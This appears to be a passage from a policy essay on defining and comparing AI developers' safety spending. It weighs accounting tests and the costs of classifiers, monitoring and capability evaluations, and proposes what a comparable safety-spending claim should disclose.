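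A lapse at Anthropic shows why the routine part matters. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), the company's bioweapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Research on better classifiers would not have helped, because the existing ones were not running. The risk was probably smaller because the users were contractors rather than the general public. Still, a developer's research spending could rise throughout such a gap, and the spending figures would not reveal the gap to outsiders.

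Running safeguards can also be expensive. Constantin reported in a separate article that OpenAI says it will not bill customers for its 20% monitoring overhead. At that rate, monitoring $180 million of computing would cost $36 million, the same as running project C for a year.

The cost of a safeguard does not show how well it works. Anthropic's real-time monitor checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. That is more than 20,000 blocked actions. Readers learn something from this count that they could not learn from a spending total, but it would be more useful to know how many of the blocked actions were dangerous and how many dangerous actions the monitor missed.

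### Project D: tests for dangerous capabilities

Most of D's money goes on running established tests. Under the OECD criteria, those tests count if they resemble a phase 3 drug trial, but not if they are routine compliance. Under the stricter experiment test, only the $2 million for new tests counts, because running an established test does not compare alternatives.

The capability-effect rule is also ambiguous. Dean and Larsen would count an evaluation as safety compute only if it has no significant effect on capabilities. This would probably include most tests for bioweapons, but tests of programming or hacking ability are more doubtful. A test of whether a model can break into computer networks may show engineers where the model is weak, and they may then train it to do better.

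It is harder to decide whether work required by law should count. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out changes to the company's own safety policy, including new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that could help develop new biological or chemical weapons. The company presumably needs tests like D's to tell whether a model has crossed them. Several recent state laws require companies to publish descriptions of their safety practices, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

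A law could require a developer to describe its safety practices without requiring it to run any particular test. The cost of writing the description would then be compliance, while the tests would still be voluntary.

If a law did require D's established tests, D's incremental cost would depend on the baseline. It would still be $10 million compared with a developer that ran no tests, but $2 million compared with one that did only what the law required.

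Work required by law should count, but on a separate line. Suppose two developers run identical $8 million tests, and the law requires only one of them to do so. If only voluntary work counts, that developer reports nothing and the other reports $8 million, although both learned the same amount about their models. There is still a good argument for the lower figure, because developers should not get credit for generosity when they had no choice. The separate line lets readers who care about voluntary effort subtract the required work.

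### Which tests and records carry over

| Test or record | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OECD's five criteria | Usable if changed | They need a safety aim, and should accept experiments that AI runs without a human researcher |
| Tax tests of uncertainty and experiment | Usable if changed | The open question must be about safety, and the exclusions for foreign and social research should go |
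| Main-purpose test | Usable if changed | The budget holder must state the aim in advance, and mixed and legally required work need their own lines |
| Apportionment by staff time and chip-hours | Usable as it stands | It works when people do safety work and other work separately |
| 80% threshold on a whole project | Unsuitable | Safety is often a small part of a large AI project |
| Shrink-back rule | Usable if changed | Developers should start with the smallest budget, not the whole project |
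| Incremental cost | Usable if changed | It should be a second figure, and the developer must record the planned cost first |
| Topic list | Unsuitable | It would count all of project A, though it can still break down a total |
| Capability-effect rule | Usable if changed | It should only divide up work that has already passed the main-purpose test |
| Restating earlier years under the current definition | Usable as it stands | It prevents false growth from a change of definition |
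| Job logs | Usable as they stand | They are good evidence of compute use, but not of purpose |
| Staff time records | Usable as they stand | Rough monthly shares are accurate enough |
| Research plans and results | Usable if changed | Tax authorities ask about the uncertainty, but a safety record must also give the aim |
| Forms filed after the year ends | Unsuitable | They come too late to show what anyone intended at the start |

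The main-purpose test is probably the best one to apply first, because it is the only one that excludes A's product work and still counts nearly everything the developer did for safety in the other three projects. But its evidence is the weakest, since it relies mainly on a manager's word.

Its result for project A is also hard to accept on its own. The developer spent $30 million directly on reducing harmful answers, some of which could presumably have led to serious harm, and none of it counts under the test. It is better to list the project as mixed-purpose and show the $30 million there than to lower the threshold for a main purpose, which would also admit a lot of ordinary product work.

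The 80% threshold suits projects that consist almost entirely of experimentation. None of the four AI projects does, so the threshold would exclude them all, even though each includes some work that almost anyone would call safety research.

Shrink-back solves this problem, but it lets a developer start with a large project and add ordinary work to it as long as experiments make up at least 80% of the total. In the part of project A that reduces harmful answers, experiments account for $27 million of the $30 million budget. The developer could add $3.75 million of product work and still count all $33.75 million. If it had to start with the smallest separate budgets, the added work would fail the test.

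Supporters of slowing AI may object to using the capability-effect rule only as a second test. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. But a regulator can use the rule to enforce such a cap without using it to define safety spending. Project A could then count towards the cap and still appear as a mixed-purpose project in the safety report.

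### When the same percentage means different work

In Dean and Larsen's illustration of a developer before any slowdown, safeguard classifiers take 4% of compute and non-capabilities research takes another 4%. A company could use either figure to say "we devote 4% of our compute to safety", or add the two and claim 8%. A company that claimed 4% might run good classifiers and do no safety research, or do the research and have no classifiers.

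Developers' published figures are no easier to compare. IT之家 reports that Anthropic calls its 6% estimate conservative because it leaves out work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as separate compute for safety classifiers. The estimate would therefore exclude project A, the running of project C, and perhaps project B. OpenAI's 20% measures the cost of monitoring, which is closest to the running of project C. Because the two percentages cover largely different kinds of work, they don't show that OpenAI does more than three times as much for safety as Anthropic.

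Safety spending as a percentage can also more than double depending on which total it is compared with. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. A developer with those accounts and a $410 million safety budget could accurately report its safety spending as 10% of its training costs or about 4% of its total expenses.

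Dates matter because total spending grows so fast. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If a developer's total spending quadruples in a year while its safety spending doubles, safety's share of the total falls by half.

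The same increase in safety compute can have different effects depending on where the compute comes from. Suppose two developers each raise safety research from 5% to 10% of their compute. One takes the extra compute from what it uses to serve customers, and the other takes it from capability research. In Gan's model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the first choice leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. The second delays them, which gives researchers more time to learn about safety before each new capability arrives but also keeps the developer at each level of risk for longer. Customers may also have to wait for better models. Readers can't tell which of these happened if a developer reports only the new share.

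Wheatley reports that Anthropic published its methods so that other developers could measure the same things. That would help, but they would have to use the same rules as well as similar headings. To be comparable, a safety spending claim should state:

1. whether it measures money, staff time or compute, and how the developer priced its own chips;
2. the total behind any percentage, including whether that total covers customers' use of the models;
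3. the exact period, with the previous period's figure under the same definition;
4. the rule for deciding what counts, and how much the developer spent on research, routine safeguards, legally required work and mixed-purpose projects;
5. what the developer cut, if anything, to pay for an increase;
6. who checked the figures, which projects they examined, and where they disagreed with the developer.

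For a claim about compute, Dean and Larsen would add explicit statements that the developer has not misclassified capabilities work or moved it to outside computers that the report does not cover. A false statement of this kind would be easier to punish than a vague percentage.

Suppose the developer of projects A to D had total expenses of $1 billion in 2026, and the law required D's established tests. It could report that it spent $56 million, or 5.6% of its expenses, on work whose main purpose was safety: $12 million on research and development, $36 million on running the classifier and $8 million on the required tests. It would list project A separately as $100 million of mixed-purpose work, of which $30 million went directly to reducing harmful answers. If it used a topic list instead, it could report that 16% of its expenses that year went to safety.
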